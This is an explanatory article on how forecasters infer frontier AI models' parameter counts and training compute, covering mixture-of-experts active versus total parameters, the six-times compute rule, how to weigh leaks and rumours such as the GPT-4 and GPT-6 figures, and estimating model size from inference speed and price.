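# What parameter counts and training-data sources reveal about frontier AI models

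## Parameters, training data and what a forecaster infers from them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Claims about its size, counted in parameters, and the source of its training data often circulate before anyone outside the developer can test the model. Forecasters treat size as a sign of how capable the model will be and how soon it will be released. They treat the data source, especially when it is another model, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing.

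### Parameters and tokens

A parameter is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. A layer that turns three input numbers into two output numbers, with one parameter for each pair of input and output, has six parameters. Language models stack much wider layers. MiniMax-M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

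Text enters the network as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The word "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". MiniMax-M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 different tokens, and MiniMax trained it on a body of text 29.2 trillion tokens long.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a large block in the layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to only a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). It therefore has both a total parameter count and an active count, which includes only the parameters used for one token. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active. MiniMax-M2 has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token, so its active count is only 9.8 billion, or about 4% of the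 total.

Headlines tend to give a model's total parameter count. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active for the French company Mistral's new flagship. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion total and also 49 billion active for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4-Pro is therefore 60% bigger in total, but both models use the same number of parameters on each token. The total still matters because it determines how much memory the hardware needs and limits how much text a model can memorise.

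### Training, and data that models make

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. For example, after it sees "The capital of France is", a small adjustment makes it more likely to predict "Paris" next time. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It usually includes fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

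DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions.

That last step is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The simplest version needs only text. For example, a large model answers a hundred thousand mathematics questions, and a small model trains on the answers. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) notes that more complex methods use the large model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. A developer can readily do this with its own models, but an outsider who sees only a rival's finished text is limited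 to the simple version.

Synthetic data is the broader term for training data that a model wrote, rewrote or selected. It includes a hundred thousand machine-written answers as well as a forum thread that a model has turned into a textbook exercise. "Trained on AI output" could describe either of these, or DeepSeek's specialists, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and count. For closed models, the count has to come from the developer, a leak or an estimate.

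### From size to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short rule approximates it:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

OpenAI set out the reasoning in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. To make a prediction, the network performs two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

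*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, divides the backward pass into two calculations. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to correct earlier layers. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's own weights. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the total is six when the forward pass's two are included. The toy layer above, with its six parameters, would need 12 operations forward and 24 backward for every token.

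Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The easy mistake is to put the total count where the active count belongs. With the sizes and pretraining token counts that DeepSeek and MiniMax published, the rule gives these results:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (active, correct) | Compute (total, wrong) |
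|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

For V4-Pro, using the total parameter count instead of the active count gives a figure that is too high by a factor of 33. The two counts are equal in a dense model, which may be why people still quote a single size.

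The rule is fairly accurate when used properly. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a fuller count for Meta's dense Llama 2 models, and the fuller count was 12% higher for the smallest model and 20% higher for the largest. The rule omits, for example, part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text.

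A forecaster risks larger errors from what the token count omits. The figures in the table cover only pretraining, so they exclude post-training and the compute used to generate synthetic data. A model generating text runs only forward passes, at roughly two operations per active parameter per token, and a developer may discard many attempts for each one it keeps. Erdil adds that generated data lets a developer use much more compute per training token, and so raise training compute without making the model bigger.

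### What developers disclose

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and its appendix listed parameters and training tokens for a series of models. Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted model size, hardware, training compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Other leading closed developers now mostly withhold the same details. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, writes that providers almost always keep the total parameter count secret, and suggests a commercial motive, since the number would let outsiders check what a model costs to run. Developers also disclose little about training data, apart from the summaries that a California law now requires. Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found companies most opaque about their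 training data, their training compute and what happens after deployment. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the later edition added companies and indicators, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Developers of open models scored above the mean.

Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from past forecasts. In December 2024, Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models under those names without publishing their sizes, so nobody can check the forecast against official figures.

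### Two chains of inference

In the first chain, the forecaster uses a model's reported size to estimate its training compute, then its level of capability, and then its release date. For example, in August 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("10-trillion-parameter models are destined to be caged"), which discussed a rumour that OpenAI's upcoming GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters. The article compared that with 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and concluded that 10 trillion meant a whole new era.

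Even if the rumour was true, the forecaster still needs to know whether 10 trillion was the total or the active parameter count, and how many tokens OpenAI used. If it used 30 trillion tokens and every parameter was active, training took 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If the model instead activated about 3% of its parameters, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, training took 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecaster can't tell whether the model marks a new era without knowing which count the rumour referred to.

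Inferring capability from compute requires a further assumption. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's size, data and compute to its prediction error, supply part of it, but prediction error is not the same as skill at useful work. A forecaster also needs a common measure of how advanced models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, on which success at harder benchmarks counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

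A parameter count doesn't indicate when a model will be released. To estimate the release date, a forecaster also has to guess when training started or finished, and how long the developer will spend on post-training and testing.

For some years, OpenAI's models clearly improved with each generation as their parameter counts grew. By Erdil's figures, they went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure did not come from OpenAI. A forecaster who extended this trend would have expected models of nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, frontier models had become smaller while they improved. Erdil estimated that the leading models at that time had about 200 billion parameters (GPT-4o) and 400 billion (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Meta's Llama 3.3, which has a publicly verifiable 70 billion, beat the original GPT-4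 on a broad index of benchmarks.

Nikolić nonetheless calls size a primary variable for understanding and comparing models, and there is a good argument for that. Without knowing size, an observer who sees one model beat another can't tell whether the winner had better methods, better data or just more parameters. But this argument assumes that the models' performance is already known, whereas a forecaster wants to use size to predict performance that nobody outside the developer has seen.

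The second chain starts from a claim that a developer trained a model on another model's output. The forecaster infers that AI progress is about to speed up, based on the idea of a synthetic-data loop, in which each model produces training data for its successor. If each round yields a better model and better data, progress might become self-reinforcing.

Erdil compares synthetic data to the way AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, generated its training games by playing against itself. But Go has rules that determine who won, and these act as a verifier, meaning anything that checks generated data against an outside standard. Test suites do this for code, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. Much of what people want from a language model has no such verifier, and repeated training on unchecked output risks model collapse, the loss of quality and variety over successive rounds.

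The chain therefore holds only if the claim is true, the generated data improved the model, and the improvement carries over into the next round. DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly meets the first condition, because DeepSeek itself describes the training. But the teachers were specialists that DeepSeek had built for the purpose, and the distillation merged their skills into one model. This does not show a cycle in which each generation produces better data for the next.

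In both chains, an error at any link carries forward. The compute rule multiplies its inputs, so if the active parameter count and the token count could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of four. If the two errors are independent, they partly offset each other on average, and the typical combined error is closer to a factor of 2.7.

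The later steps are better expressed as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of a reported size, 80% sure that a model of that size would have the predicted capability, and 80% sure of the release date given both. The chance that all three are right is then about 51%. The model might still be released on that date for other reasons, but the forecaster shouldn't then credit the size report for the correct prediction.

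Sometimes the parameter count a forecaster starts from is invented. Franzen recounts that in June 2026 a joke spread online about a giant, nonexistent Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with fake benchmark charts and, in some versions, more than 30 trillion parameters. A forecaster who multiplied 30 trillion by six and by a plausible number of tokens would get a training compute estimate that looks as precise as one based on a real count.

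## Tracing a reported parameter count to its source

Before putting a reported size into the compute rule, a forecaster should find out where the number came from. Four checks do most of the work:

1. Find the first statement of the figure. Copies often drop a caveat that the original had.
2. Ask whether the person who made it could know. A developer's staff know the size of their own model, and a cloud provider or chip supplier may know it too. Rivals, investors and journalists have only what someone told them or what they worked out.
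3. Ask whether the figure is the total or the active count. In the largest open-weight models of 2026, the total is roughly 25 to 33 times the active count.
4. Ask which version it describes. One name can cover a preview and a final release, or a large model and a small one.

The second check gives a rough ranking of sources, from most to least reliable:

| Source | Could it know? | Usual problem | Example |
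|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can count them | People quote a different version | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
| Developer's own statement | Yes | Rounding, or a plan that later changes | Elon Musk on Grok 4.20, 0.5 trillion |
| Rival's statement | Sometimes, through new hires or shared suppliers | Guesswork by someone with an interest in the answer | Musk on Claude Opus, about 5 trillion |
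| Leak to a named outlet | The leaker might | Nobody else can question the leaker | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion |
| Outside estimate | No, but others can examine the method | Wide error | Grok 3, 3 trillion |
| Anonymous post | Nobody can tell | Invention | GPT-6, 10 trillion |

The middle of the ranking is approximate. A detailed leak deserves more weight than a guess from a rival with no access to the company.

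### Open-weight models

An open-weight model's parameter count usually first appears in its model card, the page that accompanies the download. DeepSeek's card for V4-Pro gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, the same as the model's paper. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3, the Chinese company's largest model, gives 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active.

Anyone who downloads the files can check these numbers against the file sizes. In a four-bit format, each parameter takes half a byte, so 2.8 trillion parameters should fill about 1.4 terabytes. An investor's October 2026 post on East Money, *从1.6万亿到5万亿* ("From 1.6 trillion to 5 trillion"), gives 1.4 terabytes as the size of K3's weights.

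The third check matters even here. K3 has 1.75 times as many total parameters as V4-Pro, but 2.1 times as many active ones:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
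| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3.0% |

The Qwen figures come from Quartz (2026), which reported Alibaba's launch. The LongCat figures come from the East Money post, so they rank lower as evidence than the others. According to the post, LongCat-2.0's active parameter count varies between 33 and 56 billion, so 48 billion is only a typical value.

A reported count can also depend on the version of the model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview of V4-Pro and 1.7 trillion for the version that DeepSeek released in August. Because both numbers are rounded, the real difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2 trillion. A report of 1.7 trillion for V4-Pro may be correct, and so may a report of 284 billion for "DeepSeek V4" if it refers to the smaller V4-Flash.

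Publicity can also make a well-documented number less precise. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot called K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so a reader who remembers only the slogan overestimates the count by 200 billion.

### Musk's statements about Grok and Claude

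Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk often gives sizes for models that outsiders can't download:

- In November 2025 he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, as Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a table of model sizes, records.
- In February 2026 he confirmed about 500 billion for Grok 4.20 to Brian Wang of the site NextBigFuture, according to gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (2026).
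- In April 2026 he repeated 0.5 trillion for Grok 4.20, and added that this was half the size of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of its Claude Opus.
- In June 2026 he said that Grok 4.5 used a new 1.5-trillion-parameter base model called V9. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* compared this with the 0.5-trillion "v8-small" model then running Grok on X.

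Musk is in a position to know Grok's parameter counts, and his statements about the half-trillion-parameter model are consistent with one another. But they all come from one person, and none specifies whether the figure is for total or active parameters. A developer who gives a single number usually means the total.

The sizes also don't rise with the version numbers. Anyone who assumed that Grok 4.20 was as large as Grok 4 would have been wrong by a factor of six. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Heavy Is Here*, an article for Tesla owners, may contain this error, since it lists about 3 trillion parameters for the Heavy version. But Heavy may have been a different configuration, so it is worth checking a model's full name before calling two figures contradictory.

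Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 described a model that xAI still intended to train. It was weaker evidence than a statement about a finished model, because a developer can change a planned size. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* nevertheless put the figure in its headline.

Musk's comparisons imply that Claude Sonnet has 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus has 5 trillion. Anthropic has published neither figure. Musk might have gotten them from new employees, suppliers, or an outside estimate. The fractions in his comparisons are suspiciously round, and Sonnet and Opus are each a series of models that may differ in size.

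A later statement from within Musk's own companies suggests a smaller Opus. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and was training its own new model. A Cursor co-founder described that model as on par with Opus and GPT in size, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk's Acquisition* puts it at roughly 1.5 trillion parameters. If both reports are right, Opus would also have about 1.5 trillion, less than a third of what Musk implied.

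The two claims might still be compatible. *Cursor Says 1.5T Parameter Coding Model Is Training on 100k GPUs* points out that the announcement left unclear whether 1.5 trillion was the total or active parameter count, and the speakers may have had different versions of Opus in mind. But each comparison also suited the speaker, since a huge Opus makes Grok 4.20 look efficient and a 1.5-trillion-parameter Opus makes Cursor's new model look equal to the best.

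Outside estimates are closer to Musk's figure. Thompson puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion parameters. The company Pine AI, which estimates size from how many facts a model recalls, got 5.3 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.8 to 15.6 trillion. But Thompson's inputs include executives' public remarks, so his agreement with Musk may not be independent. Pine AI's result is stronger evidence because it comes from tests of the model. Musk may well be right about Opus, but his statement adds little to the evidence.

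Thompson also offers Musk's disclosure as a test of his method, since he had estimated 3 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 before Musk gave that number. The match is encouraging, but it counts as one success, not two, because both models use the same base. It was also a little lucky that the numbers matched exactly, since Thompson's estimates are broad. When he writes 2 trillion, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion.

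### Why companies state or hide a size

Developers of open models have little to lose by stating a size that anyone can count, and a record size attracts attention. A large number can also help justify spending. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported that SpaceX, in its filing for a share sale, described plans to scale Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters". Such a filing is a better source than a post on X because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors there, but this passage describes only planned growth and gives no exact count.

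Closed developers have reasons not to disclose parameter counts. One, which Nikolić described, is the risk that outsiders will work out their running costs. This secrecy creates a market for estimates. *GPT 6*, a page on Thompson's site, gives the release date for free and lists the parameter count as available to institutional clients. A paying client would still need to know whether the number came from a source inside OpenAI or from a calculation.

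### The GPT-4 leak

OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in a podcast interview that the model consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The following month the research firm SemiAnalysis, relying on unnamed sources, reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly 280 billion of them active, and 16 experts, and that it was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

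The compute rule gives a way to test whether the leaked details fit together:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

TMTPost gives about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The numbers agree at least partly because they share a source. TMTPost also repeats a detail from the same SemiAnalysis account, that OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for nearly 100 days.

The figure of about 1.8 trillion has some better support. Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagreed about the number of experts, so one was probably not just copying the other. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put OpenAI's leading model at about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies the chips and might have known, although Huang could have been using the published leak. A forecaster can reasonably work with 1.8 trillion if they label it as a leak. Other figures still circulate. IBTimes UK gave about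 1 trillion and noted that OpenAI had never confirmed it.

### The GPT-6 rumour

The claim that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters has a much weaker source. TMTPost discussed it on 11 August 2026 without saying who started it. A day earlier, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn had carried *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* ("OpenAI reveals GPT-6! Rumoured 10 trillion parameters, forced August release"), an article by Xinzhiyuan, an account on the messaging app WeChat. The article relied mainly on posts by an X account called ChrisGPT, which predicted that GPT-6, codenamed Astra, would be released in August.

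For the size, Xinzhiyuan cited several people who had said in July 2026 that OpenAI's next model would have around 10 trillion parameters. It didn't name them, so the figure traces back only to anonymous claims, which may have been copied from one another. Xinzhiyuan also treated the figure as hypothetical when comparing Astra with GPT-4 but stated it as fact elsewhere in the article.

Other versions made the figure sound more official. The English one, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6! Rumored to Have 10 Trillion Parameters, Forced August Release* (2026), has a headline that sounds like an OpenAI announcement, and its summary cites leaks of a plan to release GPT-6 "with 10 trillion parameters". TMTPost first calls the figure a rumour but later says OpenAI put it forward to show that it was ahead. On 30 August a motoring site carried Internet Info Agency's *OpenAI's Next-Gen AI Model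 Astra Enters New Testing Phase* (2026), which also had 10 trillion in its headline.

These reports differ on which model the number describes. Xinzhiyuan treated Astra as GPT-6 and described a larger model, Doug, due later in the year. TMTPost wrote that Astra had not reached 10 trillion parameters. *GPT 6* identifies Doug as the internal name of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

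OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the figure of 10 trillion, so it remains an anonymous claim. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining and a series of benchmark results but no parameter count. This omission doesn't refute the rumour, because OpenAI has kept the sizes of its leading models secret since GPT-4.

An earlier GPT-6 story shows that a detailed report can be false. In *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, Lao Guo's Learning Space reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6, codenamed Spud, on 14 April 2026, with 5 to 6 trillion parameters, a cost of over $20 billion and about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. There was no such release. In August, Wallstreetcn gave Spud's size as about "4T token", apparently confusing parameters with training data.

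### Errors that copying adds

TMTPost reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion parameters, while the East Money post lists Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion. These are almost certainly the same model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes two new models, Max and one with 27 billion parameters, so there is no obvious candidate for a separate 3.5-trillion version. Alibaba had also launched Max, at 2.4 trillion, more than a week before TMTPost's article appeared, so the lower figure is the one to use.

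The same TMTPost article attributes Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI in one paragraph and calls it Claude Mythos 5 soon afterwards. This mistake suggests that nobody checked the article's numbers carefully, though some may still be correct.

Other errors come from leaving out who made an estimate. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, wrote that Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, were "estimated to have trillions of parameters", but did not say who estimated this. TMTPost gave a figure of nearly 8 trillion for Mythos 5, also without naming the estimator. Such figures deserve no more trust than anonymous posts until someone identifies the estimator and the method.

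An assumption can come to be reported as fact in the same way. To estimate the training compute for a 10-trillion-parameter model, TMTPost assumed about 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gave 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct, but a writer who copied only the result would seem to be reporting GPT-6's training compute.

A rumoured parameter count can change even when nobody has better information. The East Money post tracks a rumour about the next model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, in which the count went from 1.6 trillion to between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion. The investor took this as a typical sign that the model was late in training and its size was not yet final. That seems unlikely, because a developer normally settles the architecture, and with it the parameter count, before pretraining begins. More likely, the two figures described different models,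 or the people spreading them didn't know the model's size.

### Counting reports as evidence

Suppose that, before seeing any reports, a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that GPT-6 has about 10 trillion parameters. If an anonymous claim of that figure is twice as likely to appear when the figure is right as when it is wrong, the claim raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

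The forecaster then finds the two Wallstreetcn versions, the TMTPost article and the motoring site's story. If all four repeat the July rumour, they would probably have appeared whether or not it was true, so the forecaster should leave the chance at 33%. If they were four more independent claims, each would double the odds again, raising them to 8 to 1, or an 89% chance.

Shared mistakes, wording and credited sources are signs of copying. Reports with none of these may still have a common origin, so the forecaster should look for a reason to think they are independent. A second piece of evidence would have to come from someone who knew GPT-6's size without relying on the July posts, or from measurements of the released model.

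## Estimating size from price, speed and hardware

Anyone with an account can time how fast a closed model writes and look up its price. Both depend partly on the model's size, because a bigger model takes more computation to run. Forecasters therefore estimate parameter counts by working backwards from the speed and price of inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

### Speed and memory bandwidth

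For each token that a model writes, the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory before they can calculate with them, and for a single user the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. This limits the speed:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can fetch each second. Nvidia's H100 chip manages 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them manage 26.8. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and each takes one byte, every token requires reading 100 gigabytes:

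26.8 terabytes per second ÷ 100 gigabytes = 268 tokens per second

A forecaster who observes 60 tokens per second can use the formula to estimate the number of active parameters. Dividing 26.8 terabytes per second by 60 gives 447 gigabytes per token, which is 447 billion active parameters at one byte each, 893 billion at half a byte, or 223 billion at two bytes. These are upper bounds, because the chips read less than 447 gigabytes per token if anything else slows the service, such as chips waiting for one another. The bounds also assume that the developer uses eight H100s and gets one token from each read, and either assumption could be wrong.

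The calculation does little to narrow down the total parameter count. A model with 447 billion active parameters could be dense, with a total of 447 billion, or it could activate 3% of its parameters, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, and have nearly 15 trillion.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds the time that chips spend exchanging results several times in each layer. Meta's open Llama 3 70B can be used to check this estimate because its size is public. At two bytes per parameter, eight H100s need 5.2 milliseconds to read the model. Erdil's approximation adds about 1.2 milliseconds for exchanges across 80 layers, which gives roughly 156 tokens per second. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150, but the agreement is partly luck, since the provider may have used a different number of chips or fewer bytes per parameter. Working backwards from 150 with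 the simple formula, which leaves out the exchanges, gives 89 billion parameters, which is 28% too high.

Providers can also run a bigger model on more chips, which offsets much of the slowdown from its size. In Erdil's model, the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count if the number of layers stays the same. A model eight times bigger would then be about half as fast, so when estimating size from speed, a twofold error in speed becomes about an eightfold error in size.

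### Many users at once

A server usually processes requests from many users in a batch, so that it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. Erdil calculates that on an H100, arithmetic takes as long as fetching when the batch reaches about 300 requests. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

Batch size affects whether a model's speed depends on its active or total parameter count. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so a single user's token needs under 2% of them. If K3 spread tokens evenly, a batch of 64 users would need about 68% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 256 would need 99%. With the larger batch, the server reads almost the whole model at every step, so speed depends on the total count.

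Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, each step reads 500 gigabytes of weights. Each step also reads every user's cache, the stored record of the conversation so far. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and about 870 users, the caches add roughly 240 gigabytes. A forecaster who ignored them would overestimate the number of parameters.

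### Price and the unknown margin

The cost of a token is the rent for the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce. At Erdil's rate of $2 per hour for an H100, eight chips cost $16 per hour. If they serve one user at 60 tokens per second, they produce 216,000 tokens in that hour, at a cost of $74 per million. If the same chips serve 100 users at once, each at that speed, the cost falls to $0.74 per million.

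Outsiders see only the price, which is the serving cost multiplied by an unknown markup. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters is known to cost $1 per million tokens to serve. If cost rises in proportion to size, a markup of 2 implies 500 billion parameters, and a markup of 10 implies 100 billion.

Open models give some idea of markups, because many companies sell access to the same weights. Erdil found that providers of Llama 3 charged less than twice their chip costs. The 70-billion-parameter version sold for 90 cents per million tokens and the 8-billion version for 20 cents, so a model almost nine times as large cost only 4.5 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic have no rival selling the same model, so they can charge more. Their costs are also hard to estimate, even for researchers who study their finances. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho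 (2026) had to raise the estimate of inference costs in *Can AI companies become profitable?* within six weeks of publishing it.

Input and output prices give slightly different clues about a model's size. A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so arithmetic limits the speed, and the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameter count. Output speed depends more on memory, and therefore on the total parameter count and the caches. But developers also set prices for commercial reasons. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same at any length. Epoch AI, which compared the two, warned that prices don't necessarily reflect costs.

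Comparing 2026 prices works surprisingly well at first. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 at $2 and $6. If price rose in proportion to size, Grok 4.5 would have 1.9 trillion parameters based on its input price and 1.1 trillion based on its output price. Musk's figure of 1.5 trillion lies between the two.

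The same method gives 4.7 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $5 and $25. That is close to the 5 trillion that Musk implied for Opus. But *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with version 4.5, and Anthropic didn't disclose that version's parameter count. At the old price, the method would have given 14 trillion. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, moved it to cheaper hardware or accepted a lower margin, and we can't tell which from the price.

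### Epoch AI's estimates

In December 2024, Erdil estimated the sizes of two closed models from speed and price. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

Erdil started from the leaked size of GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, and used a model of inference to estimate how fast and how cheaply scaled-down versions would run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per hour. A version about one-eighth the size matched GPT-4o best, which put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters. Erdil wrote that this could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, so the plausible range was about 100 to 400 billion. The estimate also depends on the GPT-4 leak, and would need to change if GPT-4 was, for example, half as big as reported.

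The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended more on an assumption about profit. Anthropic served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil calculated that a very well optimised system might have run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil chose a much smaller size mainly because Anthropic probably charged well above cost, and partly because Sonnet stayed fast with prompts of 100,000 tokens. Without the assumed profit, the evidence would have allowed a model more than four times bigger.

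Neither company has confirmed these estimates. In a follow-up, Epoch AI answered readers who asked how inference costs could reveal a model's total parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total, but more expensive than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Comparing its cost with that of dense models therefore tends to give a number between its active and total parameter counts.

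Prices from 2024 are also a poor guide to the size of current models. Kimi K3 costs the same $15 per million output tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but has seven times as many parameters as Erdil estimated for Sonnet. Better chips and sparser models, which activate a smaller share of their parameters, have made each parameter cheaper to serve.

Epoch AI's later work covers training and costs more than size. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* is about the final training run, where lower compute could mean a smaller model or fewer tokens. For its 2026 study of inference capacity, Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in and wrote that it knew little about the architecture of closed frontier models.

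### Which way the errors push

A forecaster can rarely observe the details of a closed model's inference system. Missing one of them biases the size estimate in a predictable direction:

| What the forecaster misses | Estimate from speed | Estimate from price |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses fewer bytes per parameter than assumed | Too low | Too low |
| A small model drafts tokens | Too low | Too low |
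| The servers are newer than assumed | Too low | Too low |
| The chips wait for one another or use bandwidth poorly | Too high | Too high |
| The batch is larger than assumed | Too high | Too low |
| The developer subsidises the price | No effect | Too low |
| The developer charges a high margin | No effect | Too high |

Assuming the wrong numerical precision, the number of bits used for each parameter, can easily make a size estimate wrong by a factor of two. A four-bit parameter takes up half as many bytes as an eight-bit one, so a model that uses four bits can be twice as big and run at the same speed. Many models also mix precisions. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that K3 stores most of its experts in four bits, but not attention or the shared experts, which process every token. If those parts use 16 bits, one token requires reading about 133 gigabytes, whereas assuming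 four bits throughout would give 52 gigabytes.

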